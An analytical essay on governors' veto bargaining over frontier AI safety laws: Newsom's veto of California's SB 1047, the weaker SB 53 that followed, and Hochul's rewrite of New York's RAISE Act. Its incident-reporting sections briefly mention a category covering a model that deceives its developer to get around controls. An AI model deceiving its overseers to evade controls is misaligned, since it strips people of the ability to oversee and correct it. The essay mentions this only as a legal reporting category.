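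The weaker result for three-fifths states doesn't establish that Illinois's governor has less bargaining power than California's, because few states use that threshold and the difference between the estimates for three-fifths and two-thirds was not statistically significant at the usual level. The broader comparison also depends on a handful of simple-majority states, several of them in the South, where governors have historically been weak. States seldom change their thresholds, so researchers can't easily compare a state before and after a change. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that some states may have a tradition of stronger governors that their controls don't fully capture.

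Legislators might also respond to a higher override threshold by building larger majorities, but roll-call votes from 1999 and 2000 show little sign that they routinely do. Among bills that passed with no more than 75 percent of the vote, the average majority was 64.6 percent in states with a higher threshold and 63.8 percent in states where a simple majority can override. Among all bills that passed with up to 95 percent, the average was 79.2 percent in the higher-threshold states and 80.2 percent in the simple-majority states.

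The budget results may not apply to AI bills, because a state has to pass a budget but can do without a frontier AI law. Governors also rarely publish the AI law they want, as they do with budget requests, so researchers usually can't measure how far a bill moved toward the governor's position. Hochul's proposed replacement for the RAISE Act is an exception.

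## What did the veto of California's SB 1047 change?

The veto delayed California's first frontier AI law by a year and made it much less strict. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047, omits the earlier bill's requirements for audits and the ability to shut a model down, and the state can't use it to sue developers for damages. Newsom didn't object to any of those provisions in his veto message. His main complaint was that SB 1047 selected AI models by their size, which SB 53 also does.

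### What SB 1047 would have required

According to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025), no other state or federal bill had focused specifically on extreme risks from frontier AI when Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that passed (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, as well as some cheaper models that developers made by further training a covered one.

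The bill focused on "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Harm on the same scale also counted if an AI model caused it while acting with little human supervision and the conduct would have been a crime if a person had done it.

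SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms and prevent them. The developer would have had to follow the protocol and publish it, leaving out trade secrets. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything besides training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. The bill would have prohibited release if an "unreasonable risk" remained.

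Under the bill, an outside auditor would have checked developers' compliance every year starting in 2026, and a senior executive would have signed a yearly statement. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers buying enough computing to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off.

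If a violation harmed people or property, or put public safety in imminent danger, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also have sued for damages, including punitive damages.

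### What legislators gave up before passage

Earlier versions of SB 1047 were stricter. They would have required developers to make a "positive safety determination" that a model lacked hazardous capabilities, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. It is very hard to show that a general-purpose model can't do something. The final text instead required "reasonable care", a standard that courts already use in negligence cases.

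Legislators amended the bill at least nine times. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates the last version to August 22, six days before the Assembly voted. The August changes followed suggestions from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Legislators dropped a proposed state division for frontier models and kept only the smaller Board of Frontier Models. They also removed criminal penalties for false statements and limited fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger.

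These amendments look like the trimming that the bargaining model predicts, but they mainly addressed companies' objections. Legislators who wanted to address the governor's objections had little information about them.

### Who lobbied Newsom, and what he let them know

The amendments won over part of the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI still opposed it and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. The state chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), said after the veto that the bill would have stifled innovation.

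Phillips-Robins and Singer describe critics' main objections to SB 1047. The new liability could have created large legal risks for developers. The shutdown requirement worried people who work on open models, which anyone can download and run, although the final text covered only models the developer controls. Critics also saw the rules on computing clusters as a form of surveillance.

Opposition from Newsom's party may have mattered more. In August, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, including Zoe Lofgren, asked him to veto the bill if it reached him in its current form. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it, which Tech Policy Press called a blow to its chances. A governor is easier to criticize for vetoing a bill from his party's legislators when the rest of the party supports it, and much of California's delegation in Congress did not.

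The bill's supporters included Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote to Newsom in September. The groups that sponsored the bill also argued that it was popular. After the veto, one of them, Economic Security California Action, published a statement titled *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024).

Newsom made no public veto threat while legislators could still change the bill. In May he warned against overregulating AI, but only in general terms. On September 17 he told a conference in San Francisco that he worried the bill could have a chilling effect, especially on open-source developers. The legislature had adjourned more than two weeks earlier, so legislators could no longer amend the bill in response.

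### The reasons Newsom gave

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He also noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days.

Newsom objected to how the bill decided what to regulate. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. It didn't consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so he argued that a large system would face strict standards even for basic functions. He wanted a law that could keep up with the technology and that rested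 on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving.

### Did the bill regulate size instead of risk?

SB 1047 used size to determine which developers it covered and risk to determine much of what they had to do. The developer of a harmless but very large model would still have had to write a safety protocol and hire an auditor, so Newsom's complaint that the bill applied strict standards to even basic functions was fair about the paperwork. It was much weaker as an objection to the release ban, which applied only to models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that its requirements mostly came down to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. That summary understates the release ban and the liability.

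Newsom was right that the bill would have missed some dangerous models. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing threshold every year, but it could not have changed the $100 million cost floor, so a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train would have stayed outside the law until the legislature amended it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from Newsom's own expert group, later made a similar point, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small organizations can build influential and potentially risky models. That gap is a reason to cover more models, but the veto left the large ones uncovered too.

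The alternative Newsom suggested would not have served the bill's purpose. A law based on high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data could address problems like unfair software for approving loans. SB 1047 was meant to prevent harms that don't involve deploying AI in a high-risk setting, such as a terrorist getting help with a weapon from an ordinary chatbot or a hacker stealing a model before its release.

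Timing is also a difficulty, because, as Bommasani and colleagues point out, a developer can estimate training computation before training starts but can't test a model until it exists, or measure its effect on society until people use it. A rule that depended on how people use a model couldn't have required the developer to secure it during training.

They conclude that a law shouldn't rely on training computation alone, but that it can be an easy first filter for models that need closer review. SB 1047 came fairly close to this, since it selected models by size and then required developers to test them. Letting the agency change the cost threshold would have answered much of Newsom's objection. Thresholds based on risk test results would suit the purpose even better, but Bommasani and colleagues say it is not yet clear which tests are reliable enough.

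### What the expert group found

In September 2024 Newsom asked three academics to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Their group published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 responses, and released the final version on June 17.

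The group took no position on any bill. Its main principle was "trust but verify", under which developers disclose more about their safety practices and outsiders check what they disclose. It compared AI with tobacco and oil, industries whose companies knew about risks the public was unaware of, though it did not accuse AI companies of the same motives.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended protecting whistleblowers and giving outside researchers legal protection when they test models for risks. They also recommended an incident reporting system, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users, that would initially cover a narrow list of harms. They called third-party risk assessment essential because developers can't fully understand the risks alone and outside evaluators are independent of them.

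The evidence Newsom had asked for had become more worrying since his veto. The group reported that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists. Anthropic had added stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. If evidence alone had determined how strict the next bill was, that bill should have been at least as strict as SB 1047.

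### How Wiener wrote SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, 100 days after the veto. At first it contained two of the least disputed parts of SB 1047, protection for whistleblowers and a plan for CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster for researchers. The Senate passed it on May 28, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models*, before the expert group had issued its final report. In July, about three weeks after the report, Wiener added requirements for developers to publish their safety practices and report incidents.

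The July version of the bill, which Phillips-Robins and Singer described, already had no liability provisions, audit requirement or ban on release. Comparing it with the final law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), shows that Wiener made further concessions that summer.

- The July version applied to any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The final law applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliated companies.
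- The attorney general could have replaced the computing threshold with a different measure. In the final law, the state's Department of Technology only recommends changes to the legislature.
- Developers would have had to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally. They now send the state confidential summaries.
- Developers would have had to report unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They now have to report it only if someone dies or is injured as a result.

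During the summer, legislators also added an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, but they removed it in September. Another change strengthened the bill. The July version set a threshold of more than 100 deaths for one type of reportable incident, while the final law refers to death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

Newsom's office helped draft SB 53. When Newsom signed the bill, Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation", in a statement from the California Governor's Office. Legislators therefore had a much better idea in 2025 of what the governor would accept. The Assembly passed the final text on September 12 with 59 votes, 11 more than SB 1047 had received. The Senate agreed 29 to 8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. A week before signing, Newsom hinted at his support in a conversation with former President Bill Clinton, GovTech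 reported.

### The two bills compared

The table compares the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed with the version of SB 53 that he signed.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Computing threshold kept, cost test dropped, revenue test added |
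| Safety plan | Publish and follow a protocol | Publish and follow a framework | Kept |
| Public report on each new model | Not required | Required | Added |
| Ban on release | If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | None | Dropped |
| Liability | Attorney general can sue for damages | No damages | Dropped |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None, but large developers must say how far they involved outside evaluators | Dropped |
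| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Kept but loosened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees generally, plus some contractors and advisers | Employees who work on safety risks | Kept but narrowed |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | Up to $1 million per violation | Kept but cut |
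| Checks on computing customers | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| State oversight | Nine-member board approves rules and guidance | Department of Technology recommends updates every year | Board dropped, yearly review added |
| Plan for CalCompute | Included | Included | Kept |

The penalties are harder to compare than the table suggests. SB 1047's large fines would have applied only after harm or imminent danger. SB 53 lets the attorney general act much earlier, by seeking fines when a company fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. But for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

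SB 53 differs from SB 1047 in which incidents developers must report, as well as in the deadlines. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model even if no one had yet used it to do harm, because the theft increased the risk. Most of SB 53's categories cover only incidents that have already caused death, injury or some other harm. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

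SB 53 strengthens whistleblowers' position in court. Once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their punishment, the company has to prove that it would have punished them anyway. The law also overrides new city and county rules on catastrophic AI risk, which SB 1047 would not have done.

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. SB 53's operative sections contain no such requirement, though legislators write in its introductory findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

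The delay itself deprived California of less than a year of full enforcement. SB 1047's large fines would have covered only harm from January 1, 2026, the day SB 53 took effect, and its audits would have begun then too. In 2025, California went without SB 1047's requirements that developers have a safety protocol, test for critical harms, maintain the ability to shut down their models and report incidents.

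Newsom's veto message was a poor guide to what he would sign. A reader of the message would have expected Wiener to replace the computing threshold and might have expected him to keep the audits. Instead, Wiener kept the threshold and dropped the audits. He also dropped the provisions critics had attacked most: the liability, the shutdown requirement and the checks on computing customers. Either Newsom had objections he left out of the message, or Wiener was also making concessions to companies and other legislators.

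### Did Wiener misjudge the governor, haggle with him or provoke him?

Uncertainty about Newsom best explains why SB 1047 reached his desk. He hadn't said publicly what he would do, he had signed other AI bills, and he agreed that the state needed safety rules. The August amendments also suggest that legislators wanted a law and were willing to compromise to get one. But the veto alone doesn't show that Wiener misjudged the bill's chances, since it can be reasonable to pursue a tough bill that might be vetoed.

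The events after the veto look like bargaining. Newsom promised in his veto message to work with the legislature on a new law, and within months Wiener returned with a bill that conceded a great deal. It is less clear whether Newsom vetoed SB 1047 to get a milder bill. He might have vetoed it even if he preferred it to no law, because he had good reason to be confident that Wiener would try again. But he would have acted the same way if he thought SB 1047 was worse than no law.

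The least likely explanation is that legislators passed SB 1047 to provoke a veto. Legislators who wanted a veto for show would have had no reason to soften the bill nine times, and Newsom's own party controlled both chambers. The sponsors stressed that the bill was popular, but they could have done so either to embarrass the governor or to win his signature. Wiener negotiated with Newsom's office the following year and thanked him publicly.

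Records from August 2024 could help show which of these explanations is right. If Newsom's office privately told Wiener which changes would win a signature and Wiener refused, then he foresaw the veto and either accepted it as a step in bargaining or provoked it deliberately. If the office told him nothing specific, it is much more likely that he was uncertain what Newsom would sign. Predictions that lobbyists and reporters made in the last week of August would also help, because Gilmour used the same kind of evidence to classify presidents' vetoes.

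To find out whether Newsom vetoed SB 1047 to get a milder bill, researchers would need to know whether he would have signed it if the legislature could not have passed another. The best evidence would be staff notes comparing SB 1047 with no law at all. His public statements can't settle the question, because a governor who was bluffing would also have reason to sound sincere.

### Was SB 53 simply a better bill?

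Supporters of SB 53 can argue that the extra year produced better policy. The Economic Security Project, whose affiliate sponsored both bills, says SB 53 follows the expert group's recommendations. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, the state first needs to learn what developers are doing and can add stricter duties once it knows which would help.

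The text of SB 53 gives this argument some support. It requires developers to report incidents and allows members of the public to do so, as the group proposed. When the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These considerations closely match the criteria Bommasani and colleagues set out for choosing a threshold.

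But SB 53 departs from the group's advice in ways that favor the companies. Several of its findings copy principles from the group's report almost word for word. The report named three key tools for transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing. SB 53 uses the same sentence but leaves out third-party evaluations. Another finding repeats the report's argument for greater transparency without its reference to "trust but verify."

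SB 53's revenue threshold is also in tension with the group's advice. The group warned against tests based on a company's general characteristics, partly because small companies can build risky models. SB 53 doesn't cover large companies in other industries unless they train a frontier model, but a well-funded startup with little revenue avoids most of the law's duties, however capable its model is.

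Better information may explain why SB 53 includes incident reporting and a yearly review, but not why it has no audits, since the experts thought outside checks were essential. The concessions explain the lack of audits better. The expert group was also partly a result of the bargaining. Newsom chose its leaders, and its report gave legislators a public list of ideas that he would find hard to reject. The group's effect on SB 53 is therefore partly an effect of the veto.

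### Would industry pressure have produced SB 53 anyway?

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53. The New Republic describes the law as the end of a years-long lobbying battle. If companies could get what they wanted from legislators directly, the veto may have made little difference.

The content of SB 53 fits this reading. Leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as legislators acknowledged in the bill's findings. Making the frameworks mandatory therefore mostly affected companies that were doing less. Some AI companies supported the bill. Gutierrez reports in *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* that Newsom said the bill worked with the industry without "submitting to industry".

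Other states were also moving toward transparency. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with bills in New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts as well as California. The New York and Michigan bills of mid-2025 had no liability provisions like SB 1047's, even though neither state's governor had vetoed a frontier AI bill.

Those bills are not independent evidence, however, because the veto may have influenced them too. Phillips-Robins and Singer think the bills' sponsors shifted toward transparency partly because of the fight over SB 1047. These sponsors also kept more requirements than Wiener did. In July 2025 the New York bill still banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and the Michigan bill still required yearly audits, while Wiener's bill did neither. Three bills are too few to prove anything, but the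 difference is what one would expect if a veto most affects the sponsor whose bill was vetoed.

The strongest evidence against this reading comes from 2024, when the same companies lobbied against SB 1047, with help from members of Congress, and both chambers still passed it by wide margins. The lobbying had softened the bill, but the audits, liability and shutdown requirement remained until Newsom vetoed it. Some Assembly members may have voted for the bill because they expected the veto, so those margins probably overstate how well the legislature would have resisted the companies without him.

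The audit requirement in SB 53 could help show how much of the rest of the change was due to the veto. Legislators added the requirement and then removed it within about two months, shortly before the final votes. If Newsom's office asked for the removal, legislators were still changing the bill to avoid a second veto. If companies asked for it and Wiener agreed to win votes in the Assembly, lobbying caused the removal without the governor's involvement.

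## How did New York's governor rewrite the RAISE Act without vetoing it?

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators replace almost all of its text the following year. Most of the replacement came from California's SB 53. Deals like this are common in New York. In 2025, Hochul vetoed 140 bills and negotiated changes to another 88, according to figures in New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025).

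### How a chapter amendment works

New York numbers each new law as a chapter of that year's laws, and a chapter amendment is a second bill that changes a law the governor has just signed. *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023), an explainer by the open-government advocacy group Reinvent Albany, gives an invented example. Legislators pass a bill cutting the campaign contribution limit from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor dislikes it but would look bad vetoing it, so she offers to sign if legislators then pass another bill setting the limit at $12,000. The limit drops to $2,000 when she signs the first bill and rises to $12,000 when she signs the second.

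The governor's office usually starts by sending legislators a marked-up copy of the bill, called a redline. The governor, legislative leaders, the bill's sponsors and their staffs then negotiate in private. If they agree, the governor signs the original bill and attaches an approval memorandum outlining the changes. The sponsors introduce those changes as a new bill in the next session, and most such bills become law between January and March. If they can't agree, the governor usually vetoes the original bill.

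Governors long used chapter amendments mainly to fix drafting errors. Andrew Cuomo, Hochul's predecessor, made them a way to change policy, and Hochul went further. *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them* (Bragg and Mellins, 2024) found that she had amended about one in seven bills sent to her, twice Cuomo's rate.

### Why the governor gains so much

Chapter amendments let the governor make the last offer, whereas in the bargaining model the legislature makes it. In the earlier example, the legislature preferred a law at 1, the governor preferred one at 0.3, and there was no prospect of an override. A governor who could only sign or veto the bill ended up with a law at 0.6.

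Now suppose that legislators pass a bill at 1 and the governor can respond with a different text. The governor prefers no law to a law at 1, so a veto threat is credible. Legislators prefer a light law to none, so they will accept if the governor proposes 0.3. The law ends up where the governor wants it, and legislators do worse than if they had first passed a milder bill.

Legislators could have protected themselves by passing a bill at 0.6 and refusing to change it, since a governor who likes that bill no more and no less than having no law gains nothing from a veto. But this only works if they know roughly where the governor's limit is. If a sponsor overestimates it, the governor can credibly threaten a veto and gets a chance to rewrite the whole bill.

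The result also depends on the governor being able to make a final offer. If legislators can refuse it and wait for a better one, the model predicts only that the outcome will fall between 0.3 and 0.6. Where the law ends up in that range depends on which side is more afraid of getting nothing.

### Six months to bargain

New York's governor has a short deadline to act once a bill arrives, but a bill can take months to arrive. Under legislative rules, a bill that passes the Assembly first must go to the governor within 45 days, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. If the Senate passes it first, as it did with the RAISE Act, the sponsor can have it held. By custom, legislators hold such bills until the governor asks for them. In 2023, they passed a ban on noncompete agreements in June. Hochul requested it on December 22 and then vetoed it.

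Legislators could legally send Hochul bills whenever they liked. But her office asked them to send sensitive bills in December, Bragg and Mellins report, when the holidays distract the public and a veto may do her less political damage. State Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal told Bragg and Mellins that most of his colleagues assume a bill is dead if they haven't negotiated it by Christmas.

The delay gave opponents of the RAISE Act time to campaign against it. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed more than $250,000 in New York lobbying contracts that year. It spent almost $60,000 on Google ads about the act, which appeared more than six million times, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Both sides also raised money for Hochul, who faced reelection in November 2026. In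 October, Assembly member Alex Bores, one of the act's two sponsors, co-hosted an event that raised nearly $250,000. The investor Ron Conway and the industry group Tech:NYC also held fundraisers after lobbying against the act. Hochul's spokesperson said donations don't affect her decisions.

The delay also gave Hochul a California law to copy. When the RAISE Act passed on June 12, Wiener had not yet added the safety requirements to SB 53. If legislators had sent Hochul the RAISE Act right away, she would have had to decide on it before SB 53 became law.

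### Ten days in December

The sponsors had already made concessions before the bill passed. They amended it twice in June and, along the way, removed a requirement for a yearly third-party audit and protections for whistleblowers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores said existing labor law already covered most of the whistleblower section.

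Legislators delivered the bill to Hochul on December 9, as Open States' *S 6953* (2025) records. Her office sent back a redline the same day, according to Dayen, who edits The American Prospect. The redline replaced the entire bill with text taken almost word for word from SB 53. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) and Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) described a copy their reporters had seen.

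The talks stalled immediately. The sponsors, Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, had wanted a law stronger than California's, and legislative leaders would not accept a copy of California's. People who had reviewed the redline described the governor's message as "Take it or leave it," Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. City & State's three sources thought a veto was likely if the governor did not change her position.

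These sources were anonymous, and at least some plainly preferred the original bill, so their account of the governor's tone is weaker evidence than the document itself. Hochul's spokesperson would not discuss the details. Leaking the redline to reporters weakened one advantage of bargaining in December, because the dispute was in the news within three days.

Hochul signed the bill on December 19, before the deadline. In her approval memorandum, which Berman and Oberfield quote, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She wrote that legislators had agreed to "certain clarifications".

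### The three versions of the act

The clarifications amounted to a new law, because the amending bill that legislators introduced in January 2026 repealed the whole article that the RAISE Act had created and replaced it. The table compares the bill as passed (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) with press accounts of Hochul's proposal and the text of the amending bill.

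| Provision | As passed, June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for most duties |
| Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | Not covered | Not covered |
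| Ban on release | If the model would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Incidents to report | Include events that show an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly events that have already caused harm | Mostly events that have already caused harm |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
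| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Oversight | Attorney general and the state's homeland security division | No new office reported | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Start | 90 days after signing | Not reported | January 1, 2027 |

Hochul won outright on who the law covers and on the release ban, and she conceded very little on fines. She conceded nothing on the fine for a first violation. For repeat violations, lawmakers had wanted fines of up to $30 million and Hochul had offered $1 million. They settled on $3 million.

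The amended act does limit releases indirectly. Large developers have to write a safety framework and follow it, and the attorney general can fine them if they don't. A company that promises not to release a dangerous model can therefore be fined for breaking that promise, but each company decides what to promise.

### How much the 72-hour deadline is worth

The sponsors' best-known success was keeping the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days in California. They also kept a rule that the 72 hours start when a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait until it is certain.

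But the deadline applies to fewer events. Under the bill as passed, for example, a developer whose model weights were stolen by a hacker would have had 72 hours to report the theft if there was evidence that it increased the risk of critical harm. Under the amended act, the developer has to report the theft only if it leads to death or injury. San Francisco Public Press (2026) argues that the reports will therefore record disasters instead of giving early warning of them. The main exception, as in SB 53, is that developers must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, even if no one has been harmed.

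Gounardes had seen the same condition in California's law and deliberately left it out of his bill. His communications director told San Francisco Public Press that they wrote the theft provision to "close a loophole". Hochul's office reopened the loophole by copying SB 53.

The new office may matter more than the deadline in the long run. Large developers can't operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement that identifies their owners, and they must pay the office's costs. The amending bill, as published by the New York State Senate, also lets the office write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so the state could tighten some duties without a new law. That power now belongs to an agency under the governor, whereas the bill as passed would have sent reports to the homeland security division and to the attorney general, whom voters elect separately.

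### Who had more leverage?

Hochul could let the bill die with little risk of an override. Democrats had held veto-proof majorities in both chambers for several years without using them, and by 2025 they no longer had one in the Senate, according to Cozen O'Connor's *New York Note* (2025). Richard Gottfried, who served 52 years in the Assembly, called an override "the nuclear option" and told Bragg and Mellins that governors always have bigger bombs.

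The legislators could make a veto embarrassing for Hochul. Polls showed that 84 percent of New Yorkers favored the act, San Francisco Public Press reported, and Hochul presented herself as a leader on AI safety. A veto would also have come days after President Trump's order against state AI laws. Legislators had their own reasons to want a deal, especially Bores, who was running for Congress while a political group funded by technology investors attacked him over the act.

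The simple model leaves out California's law, which changed the bargaining. Companies covered by the RAISE Act would have to follow SB 53 from January 2026 whatever New York did. A veto would therefore have left New Yorkers with roughly the protection of SB 53, and signing an exact copy of SB 53 would have added little except letting New York's attorney general enforce it. One of Lapowsky's sources saw hardly any difference between signing the copy and vetoing the bill.

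In the model's terms, SB 53 had become close to the status quo. The legislators' refusal to accept a copy of it was believable because they had almost nothing to lose. Policy alone doesn't explain why Hochul signed, since she could have had the same rules as California by vetoing the bill. Instead she accepted a shorter deadline, higher fines and a new office, which suggests that she valued avoiding a veto.

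The final text is still much closer to her proposal than to the bill as passed. San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions taken from SB 53 match California's wording by about 95 percent. That figure doesn't show how much of what she wanted she got, because her first offer may have been lighter than the law she preferred, to leave room for concessions, and the sponsors may have included the release ban expecting to trade it away. Gounardes said the governor's office would not move on using California's approach, which makes it more likely that she meant that part of the offer.

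### How California's bargain reached New York

SB 53 suited Hochul as a compromise. Her staff could propose a complete law instead of drafting one in ten days. Companies were already preparing to comply with it, and another Democratic governor had signed it. It also let her answer the industry's complaint about a patchwork of state rules. "[H]aving some consistency with California — it makes all the sense in the world," she said, according to WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025).

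Industry groups were also pushing for New York to match California. Before the signing, Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC told City & State that doing so would create a national standard. But Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's first proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording.

Her office copied SB 53 so closely that New York's act includes some of the California bill's introductory findings, among them the statement that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care". New York's law also includes the $500 million revenue test and the condition on stolen weights, both of which came out of the negotiations over SB 53. If legislators had not removed the audit requirement from SB 53 that September, Hochul's proposal would probably have included audits.

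In his State of the State address on January 8, 2026, Newsom called SB 53 "a template for the nation" and said New York had adopted California's approach.

Bores, by contrast, told City & State after the signing that the deal had proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety" (*Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*, 2025). Both descriptions are fair, because New York started from California's text and added to it, but added much less than its legislature had voted for.

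### Why legislators kept their promise

Once Hochul signed the original bill, legislators formally had the stronger position. The strict version was law, and they could have kept it by doing nothing, because the agreement had no legal force. The original act was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, 90 days after she signed it.

The arrangement holds because the two sides bargain again every year. If they bargained only once, the model would predict that legislators break their promise, and a governor who foresaw that would never sign. Legislators who went back on a deal could expect vetoes instead of amendments on their next bills, and the governor has the upper hand in the state budget talks that start in January. Reinvent Albany knew of no chapter amendment that anyone had blocked. When Democrats took control of the Senate in 2019, the new majority even passed six chapter amendments to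 bills from the previous legislature, although those bills had passed almost unanimously.

Legislators passed the promised amendments late. The Assembly passed the amending bill on March 11, legislators sent it to Hochul on March 20, and she signed it on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). By those dates, the original RAISE Act, including its release ban and $10 million fines, was formally in force for eight days, unless the state had postponed it some other way.

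### Deals outside public view

Critics of chapter amendments object that a few people can undo what the whole legislature passed. New York has 213 legislators, but perhaps a dozen officials and their staffs negotiate the changes behind closed doors. Approval memorandums sometimes leave out the specifics. Judith Enck, a former environmental adviser to two governors, told Bragg and Mellins that the Hochul administration only ever weakens bills this way. She also worries that other states may copy these backroom compromises.

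The RAISE Act fits much of this criticism. Hochul's memorandum described a complete replacement of the bill as "certain clarifications." The public learned how much was changing because someone leaked the redline. Legislators published the amending bill in January, more than two months before it became law, but by then its main terms were settled.

Defenders reply that the alternative is usually a veto. Hoylman-Sigal, who has accepted amendments to his own bills, said a sponsor who doesn't get everything "can revisit it at a future date". Cuomo's spokesperson argued that a deal is better than passing and vetoing the same bill every year. In 2025, Hochul vetoed a bill to give consumers a stronger voice in utility cases for the fifth year in a row. She has said that she would rather negotiate before a bill passes, but that legislators leave too little time by passing hundreds of bills in a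 week or so at the end of the session.

But a sponsor who accepts a weaker law can't count on improving it later. In 2023 Hochul signed a law to reveal who owns limited liability companies, after removing its public database. Federal changes later threatened to gut what remained, and in 2025 she vetoed a bill that would have protected it. At the time of the original deal, Reinvent Albany said it would have preferred a veto, so that the public could see what had happened.

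The case for amending the RAISE Act depends on whether Hochul would have vetoed the original bill. City & State's sources thought she would, but they were describing her position before she made concessions. If she was bluffing, the amendment weakened a bill that would have become law anyway. The only firm evidence is that legislative leaders, who knew more about her intentions than anyone outside the talks, settled.

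Legislators could reduce the governor's advantage by passing important bills early in the year and sending them over immediately. Blair Horner of the New York Public Interest Research Group pointed out that they would then still be in session after a veto and could try to override it. The governor would also have only ten days to bargain.

### How each side judged the result

Gounardes called the result the strongest law in the country. Berman and Oberfield, two New York lawyers, thought it went no further than SB 53 in substance and described its fines as modest. *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, notes that some safety advocates thought the amendments had weakened the act considerably. In the industry, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the act a real step toward a national standard.

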